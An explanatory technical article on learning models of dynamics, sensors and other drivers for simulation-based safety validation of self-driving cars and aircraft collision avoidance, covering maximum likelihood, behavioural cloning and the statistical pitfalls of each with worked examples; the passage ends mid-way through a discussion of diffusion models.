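# Learning models of agents and system dynamics for safety validation: maximum likelihood, behavioural cloning and Bayesian methods

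## What a system model is and why validation needs one

Safety validation checks whether a system meets a stated safety requirement in the environment where it will operate. This system, called the system under test, may be the software that drives a car, an aircraft's collision avoidance computer or a robot's controller. Engineers do much of this work in simulation, which requires a *system model*, a mathematical description of how the world moves, what the sensors report and how other people and machines act. Some of the model comes from physics, and the rest has to come from data or expert judgement. The main methods for learning it from data are maximum likelihood, behavioural cloning and Bayesian learning.

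One alternative to simulation is formal verification, which proves that a system is safe under every possible disturbance. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from validation, which examines how a full system behaves in its operating environment. Proofs scale badly to large neural networks and busy environments, and even a feasible proof starts from a mathematical model. Another alternative, testing the real system and counting its failures, seems to need no model.

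### Why real trials run out

Suppose a fleet of cars drives *D* miles and fatal crashes arrive independently at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none is $e^{-rD}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, the tester needs that chance to be at most 5%, which gives

$$D = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) presents the general form of this formula as the stopping rule in ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles without any part breaking. The rule requires the test route to cover the hazardous scenarios well enough, including those nobody has thought of. It also forbids the tester from simply driving on after a bad result, because extending the test raises the chance of passing an unsafe car.

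Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, estimates that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report, explains that in the simplest case the cars must cover 275 million miles without a death to show a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to do this.

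The American death rate has stayed at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so the required distance has hardly changed. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance required in the simplest case. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The national rate counts deaths regardless of blame, so this one counts too. A test that allows for one death at the same rate and confidence needs about 435 million miles, so Waymo's mileage is not yet enough. The company also does not yet have the miles to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme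 avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (September 2026).

Road data can settle questions about more frequent harms. By Waymo's own count, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77 for the same areas, and hundreds of millions of miles are plenty to establish a gap of that size. For rare events the data arrive late, and the delay matters more than the cost. Kalra and Paddock objected that nobody can drive the necessary distances before releasing the car, and Waymo itself calls its crash statistics "retrospective validation" and judges readiness by a separate safety case. A fleet's software also changes while the miles add up, and miles from an old version count towards a new one only if someone can argue that the change did no harm.

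The problem is greater in aviation. If a collision avoidance system should fail in no more than one encounter in a billion, the same rule requires three billion encounters without a failure, or about 5,700 years of flying at one minute per encounter. A simulator can run encounters faster than real time and in parallel, without putting anyone at risk. Regulators have begun to see results from simulation. Moss and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, report that their method for estimating failure probabilities was being used to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of machine-learning components for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

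### The closed loop and the probability of a rollout

A simulator of this kind runs a loop. At each time step *t*, the world is in some state $s_t$, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft. The sensors turn the state into an observation $o_t$, which may be wrong. The system under test chooses an action $a_t$ based on that observation, the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action affects what the system encounters next. *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), a talk at the programming conference JuliaCon, gives the example of two aircraft on a collision course. A series of unlucky observation errors can mislead the controller into bad decisions that end in a collision, though a single error might have been harmless.

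One simulated run through the loop is a rollout, written $\tau = (s_1, o_1, a_1, s_2, \dots, s_{T+1})$. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of everything that happened in it:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(o_t \mid s_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid o_t)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The first factor is the initial-state distribution, which describes how runs begin. The remaining factors, repeated at every step, are the observation model, the policy $\pi$ of the system under test and the transition model. Using this product means assuming that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. For example, the state must include a driver's tiredness if it affects what happens in the next second. If the controller has a memory, that memory must be part of the policy's input.

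Other drivers and pilots have no factor of their own here, because they sit inside the transition model. Writing *b* for what another driver does and $\pi_B$ for the agent model, the learned policy that stands in for that driver, the transition splits into

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \sum_b \pi_B(b \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, b).$$

The split is useful because the two parts have very different origins. Mechanics describes how a car slows under braking, but whether the driver brakes depends on human behaviour, which the equations of motion don't include.

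| Term | What it describes | Known or learned |
|---|---|---|
| $p(s_1)$ | How runs begin | Learned from records, or fixed by the tester |
| $p(o_t \mid s_t)$ | What the sensors report | Learned, sometimes with help from the maker's error figures |
| $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ | The system under test | Known, since the tester can run it |
| $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, b)$ | Physical motion | Partly known; friction, gusts and wear need data |
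| $\pi_B(b \mid s_t)$ | Other people and machines | Learned |

"Known" in the third row means only that the tester can feed the system an observation and record its action. The tester may not know why a neural network brakes when it does. This is what Corso and colleagues mean in their survey by treating the system as a black box.

Testers have some choice over which parts of a system model to treat as known and which to learn. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) treats the output of the car's perception system as the only random quantity. Once the perception system detects an obstacle ahead, the braking and its effect on speed follow with certainty. That leaves only one distribution to learn, but it requires assuming that everything else in the simulation is exactly right.

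*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) adds a factor to the product, $d(x_t \mid s_t)$, for a disturbance $x_t$ such as a gust or a sensor error. The disturbance includes all the chance events that the tester wants to control. If separate and independent parts of $x_t$ drive the sensors, the controller and the motion, averaging over them gives back the original product. The learning problem is then to model $d$, which engineers typically build from real-world data or expert knowledge.

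### Safety requirements and the failure probability

A safety requirement is a rule that every rollout either satisfies or violates. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation, where two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. A violation of this rule is a near mid-air collision. Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens, so that a program can check each rollout without human judgement.

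Let $\psi$ stand for the set of rollouts that keep the requirement. The failure probability is the expected value, over rollouts, of a quantity that equals 1 when the rollout breaks the requirement and 0 when it does not:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\tau \notin \psi\}\big] = \int \mathbf{1}\{\tau \notin \psi\}\,p(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The failure probability $P_{\text{fail}}$ is defined for a stated distribution of conditions. If every run starts with two aircraft already converging, $P_{\text{fail}}$ is a probability per encounter. Converting it to a rate per flight hour requires a separate estimate of how often aircraft converge.

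The plainest way to estimate it is to simulate *N* rollouts and report the share that fail. For a probability near one in a billion this takes billions of runs, as Delecki and colleagues point out, which is too many for a detailed simulator. Importance sampling reduces the number. The tester draws disturbances from another distribution *q* that makes failures common, then weights each failure by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under *q*. In the product above nearly everything cancels, and the weight comes down to

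$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The method saves computing time, but the weights still depend on *d*. If *d* assigns violent gusts a tenth of their true probability, every failure that needs one violent gust gets a tenth of its proper weight in the estimate, whichever *q* the tester chooses.

Every simulated failure probability is conditional on the learned terms of the system model, so we write it as $P_{\text{fail}}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ denotes the parameters of those terms. A billion simulated runs without a failure tightly bound this probability for the value of $\theta$ used in the simulator. They bound the risk on the road only if the learned terms are accurate in the situations that lead to failures, and recordings of ordinary traffic tend to contain few of those situations.

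Falsification depends less on the model's probabilities, because the tester is looking for any disturbance that makes the system fail. A failure that engineers can reproduce on a test track is useful regardless of its likelihood under the model. Finding the *most likely* failure, or estimating the failure probability, requires a model of how likely disturbances are.

*Algorithms for Validation* (2026), a textbook by Mykel Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, poses the problem this way. MIT Press has announced it for about 10 November 2026. According to the description at Penguin Random House, the book begins with techniques for putting validation problems into a common structure, then covers the search for failures, the estimation of their probability and formal methods. It is one of several sources for this framing, and the four writers also produced much of the research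 behind it. A Stanford course, *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*, follows a similar order, starting with model fitting, model validation and the specification of properties.

### Validating a system and testing a model

"Model validation" in that course list can mislead newcomers, because it is a different task from validating the system. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) defines validation as assessing whether a physical quantity lies within some tolerance of the model's prediction, where the model's intended use determines the tolerance. Balci (1998), in a handbook chapter on simulation, likewise asks for satisfactory accuracy within the model's domain of applicability, and uses "model testing" for the search for errors in the model. From here on, *validation* means judging the system under test, and *testing the model* means judging the learned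 model.

When a simulated aircraft comes too close to another, the result is evidence about the real system only if the model is sound. If the simulated altimeter errs by 20 feet where recorded altimeters err by 60, the model is wrong, and this casts doubt on every simulation result, including those that suggest the system is safe. How much error is acceptable, and in which quantities, depends on the purpose of the study. A driver model that predicts average speed to within 2% may be excellent for studying fuel use but worthless for studying collisions if its drivers never brake hard.

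### A car that may brake

The dependence on learned terms is easy to compute in a small example. A car under automatic control follows another car on a straight road. Each second, the driver in front may brake hard, with an unknown probability $\theta$ that is the same every second, whatever happened before. The tester knows everything else, including the controller, the brakes, the sensors and the starting gap. The requirement is that the cars do not touch. The data are 2,000 seconds of recordings of the driver in front, a little over half an hour, with no hard braking.

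Real drivers brake in response to traffic, so the constant $\theta$ is a deliberate simplification. It leaves one learned number in the whole model. In a run of *T* seconds the driver brakes hard at least once with probability $1-(1-\theta)^T$. If the following car hits the one in front in a fraction *c* of the runs in which this happens, and never otherwise, then

$$P_{\text{fail}}(\theta) = c\,\big[1-(1-\theta)^T\big].$$

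The controller's quality affects the failure probability only through *c*, which the tester can measure by making the simulated driver brake as often as needed. The tester has to estimate the other factor from the recordings, which leave it very uncertain. A driver who brakes hard once in 1,000 seconds on average would still produce a recording of this length with no hard braking about 13.5% of the time, and a driver who brakes hard once in 10,000 seconds would do so 82% of the time. With the same controller, these two drivers give failure probabilities for a one-minute run that differ by a factor of almost ten. If the tester sets $\theta = 0$, the simulated driver never brakes hard, so even a controller with no brakes passes every run.

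The learning methods determine what goes into the model. Maximum likelihood chooses the single parameter value that makes the recorded data most probable. Bayesian learning starts with a probability distribution over the possible values and uses the data to update it to another distribution, the posterior. The textbook *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2015) covers both as ways of learning parameters. Behavioural cloning fits a policy to recorded pairs of situation and action, so that the model acts as the recorded person did. In practice, this usually means using maximum likelihood to fit the policy $\pi_B(b \mid s)$ that makes the recorded actions most probable.

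## Maximum likelihood estimates of dynamics and sensors

To learn a transition model, an engineer starts with recordings of the real system and a family of candidate models, one for each value of the parameters $\theta$. Each candidate assigns a probability to the recordings. The likelihood is this probability as a function of $\theta$, with the recordings held fixed, and maximum likelihood estimation picks the $\theta$ that maximizes it.

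For a recorded run the likelihood is just the rollout probability $p(\tau)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log p(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p(o_t \mid s_t) + \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t) + \log p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big].$$

If $\theta$ appears only in the transition model, every other term is a constant and has no effect on where the maximum lies. What remains is

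$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \ell(\theta), \qquad \ell(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Taking the logarithm does not change which parameters maximise the likelihood, and it avoids multiplying thousands of small numbers until the result rounds to zero. It also turns the product into a sum. If the terms of the sum share no parameters, separate teams can fit the sensor and motion models to different datasets, while a third team fits the agent models by behavioural cloning. All of this assumes that the recordings contain the true states.

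### Counting transitions

The simplest case has finitely many states. Let $\theta_{ij}$ be the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, and let $n_{ij}$ be the number of such moves in the recordings. Then $\ell = \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\log\theta_{ij}$, and the probabilities out of each state must sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero under that constraint makes $n_{ij}/\theta_{ij}$ the same for every *j*, which gives

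$$\hat\theta_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}.$$

*ML Parameter Estimation* (Krishnamurthy, 2013) derives the same ratio, the number of jumps from *i* to *j* divided by the number of visits to *i*. If the jumps depend on the action, the engineer keeps a separate table of counts for each action.

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. According to *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, its designers assumed that a pilot begins to obey a first instruction with probability 1/6 in each second, which gives an average delay of five seconds. A maximum likelihood estimate from recorded delays with that average would also be 1/6, since each pilot contributes, on average, five seconds without a response and one with. But the model also implies that one pilot in six reacts at once and that about one in 38 waits twenty seconds or longer. If the recorded delays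 all fell between three and seven seconds and averaged five, the estimate would still be exactly 1/6, because it depends only on the average. The spread of delays in the model comes entirely from the assumption that the probability is constant.

Tables of counts also grow quickly with the number of variables. Ten bins each for speed, gap and closing speed make 1,000 cells, so the 2,000 seconds of braking data would provide two observations per cell on average and leave many cells empty.

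Even with a single cell, the braking data cause trouble. With *m* hard brakings in *n* seconds the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(\theta) = m\ln\theta + (n-m)\ln(1-\theta),$$

and for *m* above zero its derivative vanishes at $\theta = m/n$. The recordings have *m* = 0 and *n* = 2,000, which leaves $\ell(\theta) = 2000\ln(1-\theta)$. This falls as soon as $\theta$ rises above zero, so the estimate is $\hat\theta = 0$, the value at which every controller passes every run.

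The estimate $\theta = 0$ does maximize the likelihood, because it makes the recording certain and no other value does. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* gives an aviation example in which a week of flights without a mid-air collision produces an estimated collision probability of zero, and rejects this conclusion as unreasonable. The driving data hardly distinguish a driver who never brakes hard from one who does so once in 10,000 seconds. A Bayesian posterior retains this uncertainty, which a point estimate discards.

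### Linear dynamics with Gaussian noise

For continuous quantities such as speed, engineers usually start with a linear model. *Intro to learning; System identification and adaptive control* (2026), a Stanford lecture, uses the form

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where *x* is the state, *u* the control input and $\varepsilon$ the noise. If the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the log-likelihood of *n* transitions is

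$$\ell(a,b,\sigma^2) = -\frac{n}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t}\,(x_{t+1} - a x_t - b u_t)^2.$$

For any value of $\sigma^2$, the best *a* and *b* minimise the sum of squares, so maximum likelihood reduces to least squares. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero then gives the mean squared residual as the estimated noise variance.

Take a car whose loss of speed over one second is $y = b\,u + \varepsilon$, where *u* is brake pressure in some convenient unit. Four trials at pressures 1, 2, 3 and 4 give losses of 1.2, 1.7, 3.0 and 4.1 metres per second. The least-squares coefficient is

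$$\hat b = \frac{\sum u\,y}{\sum u^2} = \frac{1.2 + 3.4 + 9.0 + 16.4}{30} = 1.0.$$

The residuals are 0.2, −0.3, 0 and 0.1, so $\hat\sigma^2 = 0.14/4 = 0.035$ and $\hat\sigma$ is about 0.19 metres per second. This is probably too low, because the fitted coefficient absorbs some of the scatter. With four observations and one coefficient, the expected estimate is only three quarters of the true variance. The shortfall disappears with more data, but with little data the model tends to have too little noise, and rare failures are more sensitive to the noise level than average behaviour is. The straight line is also unrealistic at a pressure of 12, where it predicts a loss of 12 metres per second in one second, which is more than ordinary tyres can manage.

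Least squares can estimate *a* and *b* well without Gaussian noise. If the errors have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation, it is the best linear unbiased estimator whatever their distribution, as *Intro to learning; System identification and adaptive control* notes. But a simulator has to draw noise samples, so it needs the shape of the distribution too. Diehl (2025) shows in *Lecture Notes on Modelling and System Identification* that when errors have a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, the maximum likelihood estimate minimises absolute residuals instead of squared ones. This makes the coefficients less sensitive to outliers. For safety testing, the noise model still has to include those outliers, because a large residual may be the gust or skid that the tester is looking for.

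The inputs also affect which parameters the data can identify. If the driver never touched the brake, *u* is zero throughout and the data contain no information about *b*. If an existing controller sets $u_t = -k x_t$, the recordings obey $x_{t+1} = (a - bk)x_t + \varepsilon_t$, and every pair (*a*, *b*) with the same $a - bk$ fits equally well. These pairs give different predictions under a new controller, which is usually what the simulation is meant to test. The remedy is to use inputs that vary enough to identify the system exactly given unlimited data, which control engineers call persistent excitation.

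### Neural networks that output a distribution

When the dynamics aren't linear, a neural network can take the state and action and return a mean $\mu_\theta(s,a)$ and a variance $\sigma^2_\theta(s,a)$ for the next state. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for a single continuous quantity is

$$-\ell(\theta) = \sum_t\left[\tfrac12\ln\!\big(2\pi\sigma^2_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big) + \frac{\big(s_{t+1}-\mu_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2_\theta(s_t,a_t)}\right].$$

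This minimization problem has no closed-form solution, so an optimizer adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to reduce the loss and may stop at a local minimum. For discrete outcomes, the network outputs a probability for each one, and the loss is the negative log of the probability assigned to the observed outcome.

The flexible variance causes problems that the linear model doesn't have. If the network reproduces one observation exactly, shrinking the variance there to zero drives the loss to minus infinity. Engineers therefore set a minimum variance and stop training when the likelihood of held-out recordings stops improving. The variance also weights the observations, because the gradient of the loss with respect to $\mu_\theta$ contains each error divided by $\sigma^2_\theta$. For the same error, an observation with ten times the standard deviation contributes a hundredth as much to the gradient.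 A network can thus treat the car's motion on an unusual road surface as noise and never learn to predict it.

A single Gaussian also cannot represent two distinct paths. If cars ahead sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the mean that best fits the data is a path into the obstacle. A network that outputs a mixture of several Gaussians can represent both paths, and is trained by maximum likelihood in the same way.

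### Fitting the sensors

Fitting an observation model requires pairs of true states and sensor readings, with the true states usually coming from a better instrument or human annotators. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) model everything between the world and the car's decision software as one unit, so the simulator does not have to produce artificial camera images. They replayed sensor recordings from nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes, through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They then matched each annotated object with the software's output for that object.

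Their model has two parts, one for whether the software detects an object and one for the error in the reported position. Both depend on where the object is and how much of it is visible. The model divides the area around the car into a grid of 30-degree sectors and ten-metre rings, with four levels of visibility, and each cell has seven parameters. Two describe detection, and the other five are the means, spreads and correlation of a Gaussian error in distance and angle. Within a cell, the maximum likelihood estimates are count ratios for detection and sample averages for the error.

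A grid of this kind that reaches 100 metres has 480 cells and 3,360 parameters, and many cells contain few objects. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore added a prior assumption that neighbouring cells are similar. A cell with no data takes the average of its neighbours, while a cell with plenty of data keeps the estimate from its own data. This goes beyond plain maximum likelihood, which cannot estimate a value for an empty cell.

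A smooth formula is the alternative to a grid. For an object at range *r* in fog of density *f*, one could write

$$P(\text{detected} \mid r, f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 r + \beta_2 f)}}$$

and choose the three coefficients that make the recorded hits and misses most probable. The 2023 model leaves weather out, but the same group's earlier *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) allows for it, either through continuous variables such as fog density or through separate models for day and night.

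Sensor models need to represent position error as carefully as detection. In simulations of a pedestrian stepping into the road, Piazzoni and colleagues found that a camera-only model detected the pedestrian about as often as a lidar model. But it estimated the pedestrian's position so inaccurately that the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs, compared with none for the lidar model.

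Choices made before fitting can also remove errors from the data. Piazzoni and colleagues match a reported object to a true one only if their positions are within ten metres of each other. A report twelve metres off therefore counts as a missed object and a false detection. Their model does not generate false detections, so the simulation includes only the missed object.

### Sensor errors that persist

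Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the pedestrian in all ten frames of a given second is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. Now suppose the overall miss rate is still 10%, but after a miss the next frame is also a miss 80% of the time, perhaps because the pedestrian is behind a parked van. The chance becomes $0.1 \times 0.8^9$, about 1.3%. The second detector has the same detection rate as the first but is far more likely to miss the pedestrian for a full second, in which a car at 72 kilometres an hour travels 20 metres.

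A sensor model can represent dependence between successive errors if its state includes the previous outcome. Piazzoni and colleagues model detection as a Markov chain, in which the chance of detecting an object depends on whether the software detected it at the previous step. Fitting the model still requires only counting how often a miss follows a miss and how often a miss follows a hit. Their position errors are less realistic, because the model draws each one independently. A controller that averages 25 independent errors, each with a standard deviation of one metre, reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 metres. If each error instead retains 90% of the previous one, with the same standard deviation, averaging reduces it only to about 0.7 metres. Nearly all controllers smooth their inputs, so a simulation with independent errors overstates their performance. The retained fraction is easy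 to estimate by least squares on successive errors.

Aircraft altimeters are an extreme case. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* attributes their errors to atmospheric pressure gradients and calibration, so an altimeter that reads 60 feet high will probably do so for the whole encounter. A reasonable model draws one offset per aircraft, adds a little noise to each reading, and rounds the result to 25 or 100 feet, as the aircraft's transponder does. Estimating the spread of these offsets requires data from many aircraft, because even a thousand readings from one altimeter provide information about only one offset.

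### States that nobody recorded

Recordings often don't contain the true state. A traffic recording doesn't show a driver's attention, and a radar track is a series of noisy positions. Treating the readings as the true state biases the estimates. Diehl opens his notes with an experimenter who repeatedly measures a resistor's voltage and current. Three plausible formulas applied to the same readings converge to three different resistances as the data grow. In the linear model without a control input, regressing each noisy reading on the previous one gives $a$ multiplied by the share of the readings' variance that comes from the true state. If $a$ is 0.95 and the sensor noise has a tenth of the state's variance, the estimate tends to 0.86. Simulated disturbances would then halve in about five steps, whereas real ones take more than thirteen.

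Expectation-maximisation, or EM, deals with hidden states by alternating between two steps. The computer starts from a guess at $\theta$. In the expectation step it works out how probable each hidden state is at each moment, given the *whole* recording, including what came later. In the maximisation step it re-estimates $\theta$ with these probabilities in place of the missing records. For a hidden Markov chain, as Krishnamurthy shows, the count ratio survives almost unchanged:

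$$\theta_{ij}^{\text{new}} = \frac{\text{expected number of jumps from } i \text{ to } j}{\text{expected number of visits to } i}.$$

A moment when the driver was distracted with probability 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a visit to the distracted state. For the linear model with noisy readings, the same procedure separates motion noise from sensor noise.

EM never lowers the likelihood from one iteration to the next, but it can converge to a local maximum, and it does not by itself provide error bars. It also chooses hidden states only to explain the readings, so a state that an engineer labels "distracted" may reflect something other than attention, such as heavy traffic.

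### What the estimate converges to when the model is wrong

Write $p^*$ for the real process. As the number *n* of observations grows, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value under $p^*$, which splits in two:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\ell(\theta) \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p^*] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\log\frac{p^*}{p_\theta}\right].$$

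The last quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Since $\theta$ appears nowhere else on the right-hand side, maximising the likelihood in the limit means minimising the divergence. Krishnamurthy uses this argument to show that the estimate converges to the true parameter when one exists. When the model is misspecified, there is no true parameter, but the limit still holds, and the estimate converges to the member of the family with the smallest divergence, if that member is unique.

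For a transition model the divergence is an average over situations,

$$\sum_{s,a} f(s,a)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid s,a)\big),$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the share of the recordings spent in state *s* with action *a*. Everything therefore depends on what the recordings happen to contain. Go back to the brakes, and suppose that *b* is 1.0 on dry roads and 0.2 on ice, that 1% of the data come from ice, and that the driver brakes equally hard on both. A model with one coefficient for all roads converges to 0.992. It is excellent on dry roads, while on ice it predicts almost five times the real braking. Ten times as much data from the same mix of roads would change nothing. Adding the road surface to the state would fix the problem, and so would a separate model for ice.

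Maximum likelihood can misfit the tails of a distribution for the same reason. Suppose 99.9% of gusts follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the other 0.1% follow one with standard deviation 10. The best single Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1.05 and looks like a near-perfect fit on a histogram of ordinary gusts. But the true probability of a gust beyond 6 is about one in 1,800, while the fitted model puts it at roughly one in 100 million, which is too low by a factor of 50,000. This mismatch lowers the average log-likelihood by only about 0.04. Each recorded event that the model makes nearly impossible lowers the likelihood sharply, but such events are too rare to change the average much.

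Even a textbook fit shows the effect. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* fits a Gaussian to aircraft speeds, with mean 100.2 knots and standard deviation 31 knots, and calls the result a fairly reasonable approximation. That is true for most purposes, but about one in 1,600 airspeeds sampled from it would be negative.

### Confidence intervals and when they fail

With enough independent data and a correct model, the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately Gaussian around the true parameter. Its variance is the inverse of the Fisher information, the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the true value. No unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance, a result known as the Cramér-Rao bound. In practice engineers don't know the true value, so they measure the curvature at the estimate, a step that Diehl describes as heuristic. The usual 95% interval for one parameter is

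$$\hat\theta \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{-\ell''(\hat\theta)}}, \qquad \text{which for a count ratio becomes} \qquad \hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}}.$$

For the braking data, the Gaussian approximation gives an interval of zero plus or minus zero, which would mean the driver certainly never brakes hard. The approximation works only when the likelihood peaks inside the permitted range, and here the maximum is at the edge. It is also unreliable when there are few events. Two hard brakings in 2,000 seconds would give an interval from −0.0004 to 0.0024, which includes impossible negative probabilities. An exact calculation avoids these problems. With no hard braking observed, solving $(1-\theta)^{2000} = 0.05$ gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.0015 per second, so the chance of at least one hard braking in a one-minute run could be anywhere from zero to 8.6%.

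The formula also counts every second as an independent observation. If some drivers brake hard far more often than others, 2,000 seconds from a single driver contain little information about the rest, and the interval comes out much too narrow. The interval is infinitely wide when the data can't separate two parameters, as with the controller that always set $u_t = -k x_t$, because the likelihood is flat in one direction and the information there is zero. Large neural networks have many flat directions, because very different weights can produce the same predictions.

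Misspecification is harder to notice. The variance formula assumes that the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood, *M*, equals the average square of its slope, *G*. Diehl proves this equality only for a correct model. When the model is wrong, the two generally differ and the variance is closer to $M^{-1} G M^{-1}$, which engineers can estimate from the data. This corrects the interval's width, but the interval is still centred on the parameter with the smallest divergence. With a million recorded braking events, the corrected interval for the single brake coefficient would run from about 0.9918 to 0.9922, although the true value on ice is 0.2.

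## Behavioural cloning as a model of other agents

To learn an agent model $\pi_B(b \mid s)$ by behavioural cloning, an engineer trains a network to predict the action in each recorded pair of situation and action, $(s_i, b_i)$. Training minimises the average error over the *N* pairs,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, b_i\big).$$

The error measure $\ell$ is usually squared error for continuous actions and cross-entropy for discrete ones, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., 2026). Minimising either is equivalent to maximum likelihood, since cross-entropy is $-\log \pi_\theta(b_i \mid s_i)$ and squared error is the same quantity, up to constants, when $\pi_\theta$ is Gaussian with fixed variance.

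### Cloning an expert and cloning the public

Engineers first used cloning to build controllers. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University, among the earliest successes. Its network had a single hidden layer of five units and turned a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels into a steering command. A controller of this kind needs one good action in each situation, and engineers would rather it did not copy the expert's hesitations and mistakes.

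A tester who clones ordinary drivers needs a model that reproduces their hesitation and mistakes. For example, when drivers waiting to turn across traffic face a certain gap, 70% might wait, 29% might go, and 1% might pull out and then stop halfway. A model that always waits predicts the recorded action 70% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible here. A model that draws its action from the true distribution matches the recorded action only about 57% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.29^2 + 0.01^2$). Accuracy therefore ranks the model that always waits higher, although it never stops halfway across the road, which may be the one case the tester cares about. Cross-entropy ranks the two models correctly, because it gives an infinite loss to a model that assigns zero probability to something drivers did.

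### Two ways round an obstacle

Squared error has the same trouble as a single Gaussian with an obstacle that cars pass on either side. Suppose a thin post stands in the road. Half the drivers pass with the centre of the car one metre to its left (*b* = −1) and half one metre to its right (*b* = +1). If the model predicts a single path *m*, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12(m-1)^2 + \tfrac12(m+1)^2 = m^2 + 1.$$

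This error is smallest at *m* = 0, the path straight into the post. That path has an error of 1, while each path that real drivers took has an error of 2. Using absolute error does not rule out the collision either, since every path from −1 to +1 then has an error of 1.

Fitting the variance as well gives a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the cars are 1.6 metres wide, 58% of the paths drawn from this Gaussian hit the post.

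A mixture of two Gaussians can represent both paths, but the shape of each component still matters. If each has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, 2.3% of the simulated cars hit the post, whereas real drivers notice when they are too close and correct their path. The engineer must also choose the number of components in advance, and Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) doubt in *SMART* that a fixed number will cover the variety of real driving.

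Another option is to divide the possible paths into bins and have the network output a probability for each. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the bins at −1 and +1 each have probability one half and the bins between them have probability zero. The distribution can take any shape, but this method rounds every action to its bin.

Diffusion models keep the actions continuous. In training, the computer mixes each recorded path with random noise,

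$$y = \sqrt{\alpha}\,b + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon,$$

and the network learns to predict the noise $\varepsilon$, which amounts to predicting *b*. To generate a path, the computer starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The training loss is again squared error, so it may seem odd that the result avoids the post. The reason is that the network averages only over paths that are compatible with the current noisy value *y*. In the post example this average is

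$$\mathbb{E}[b \mid y] = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}\,y}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

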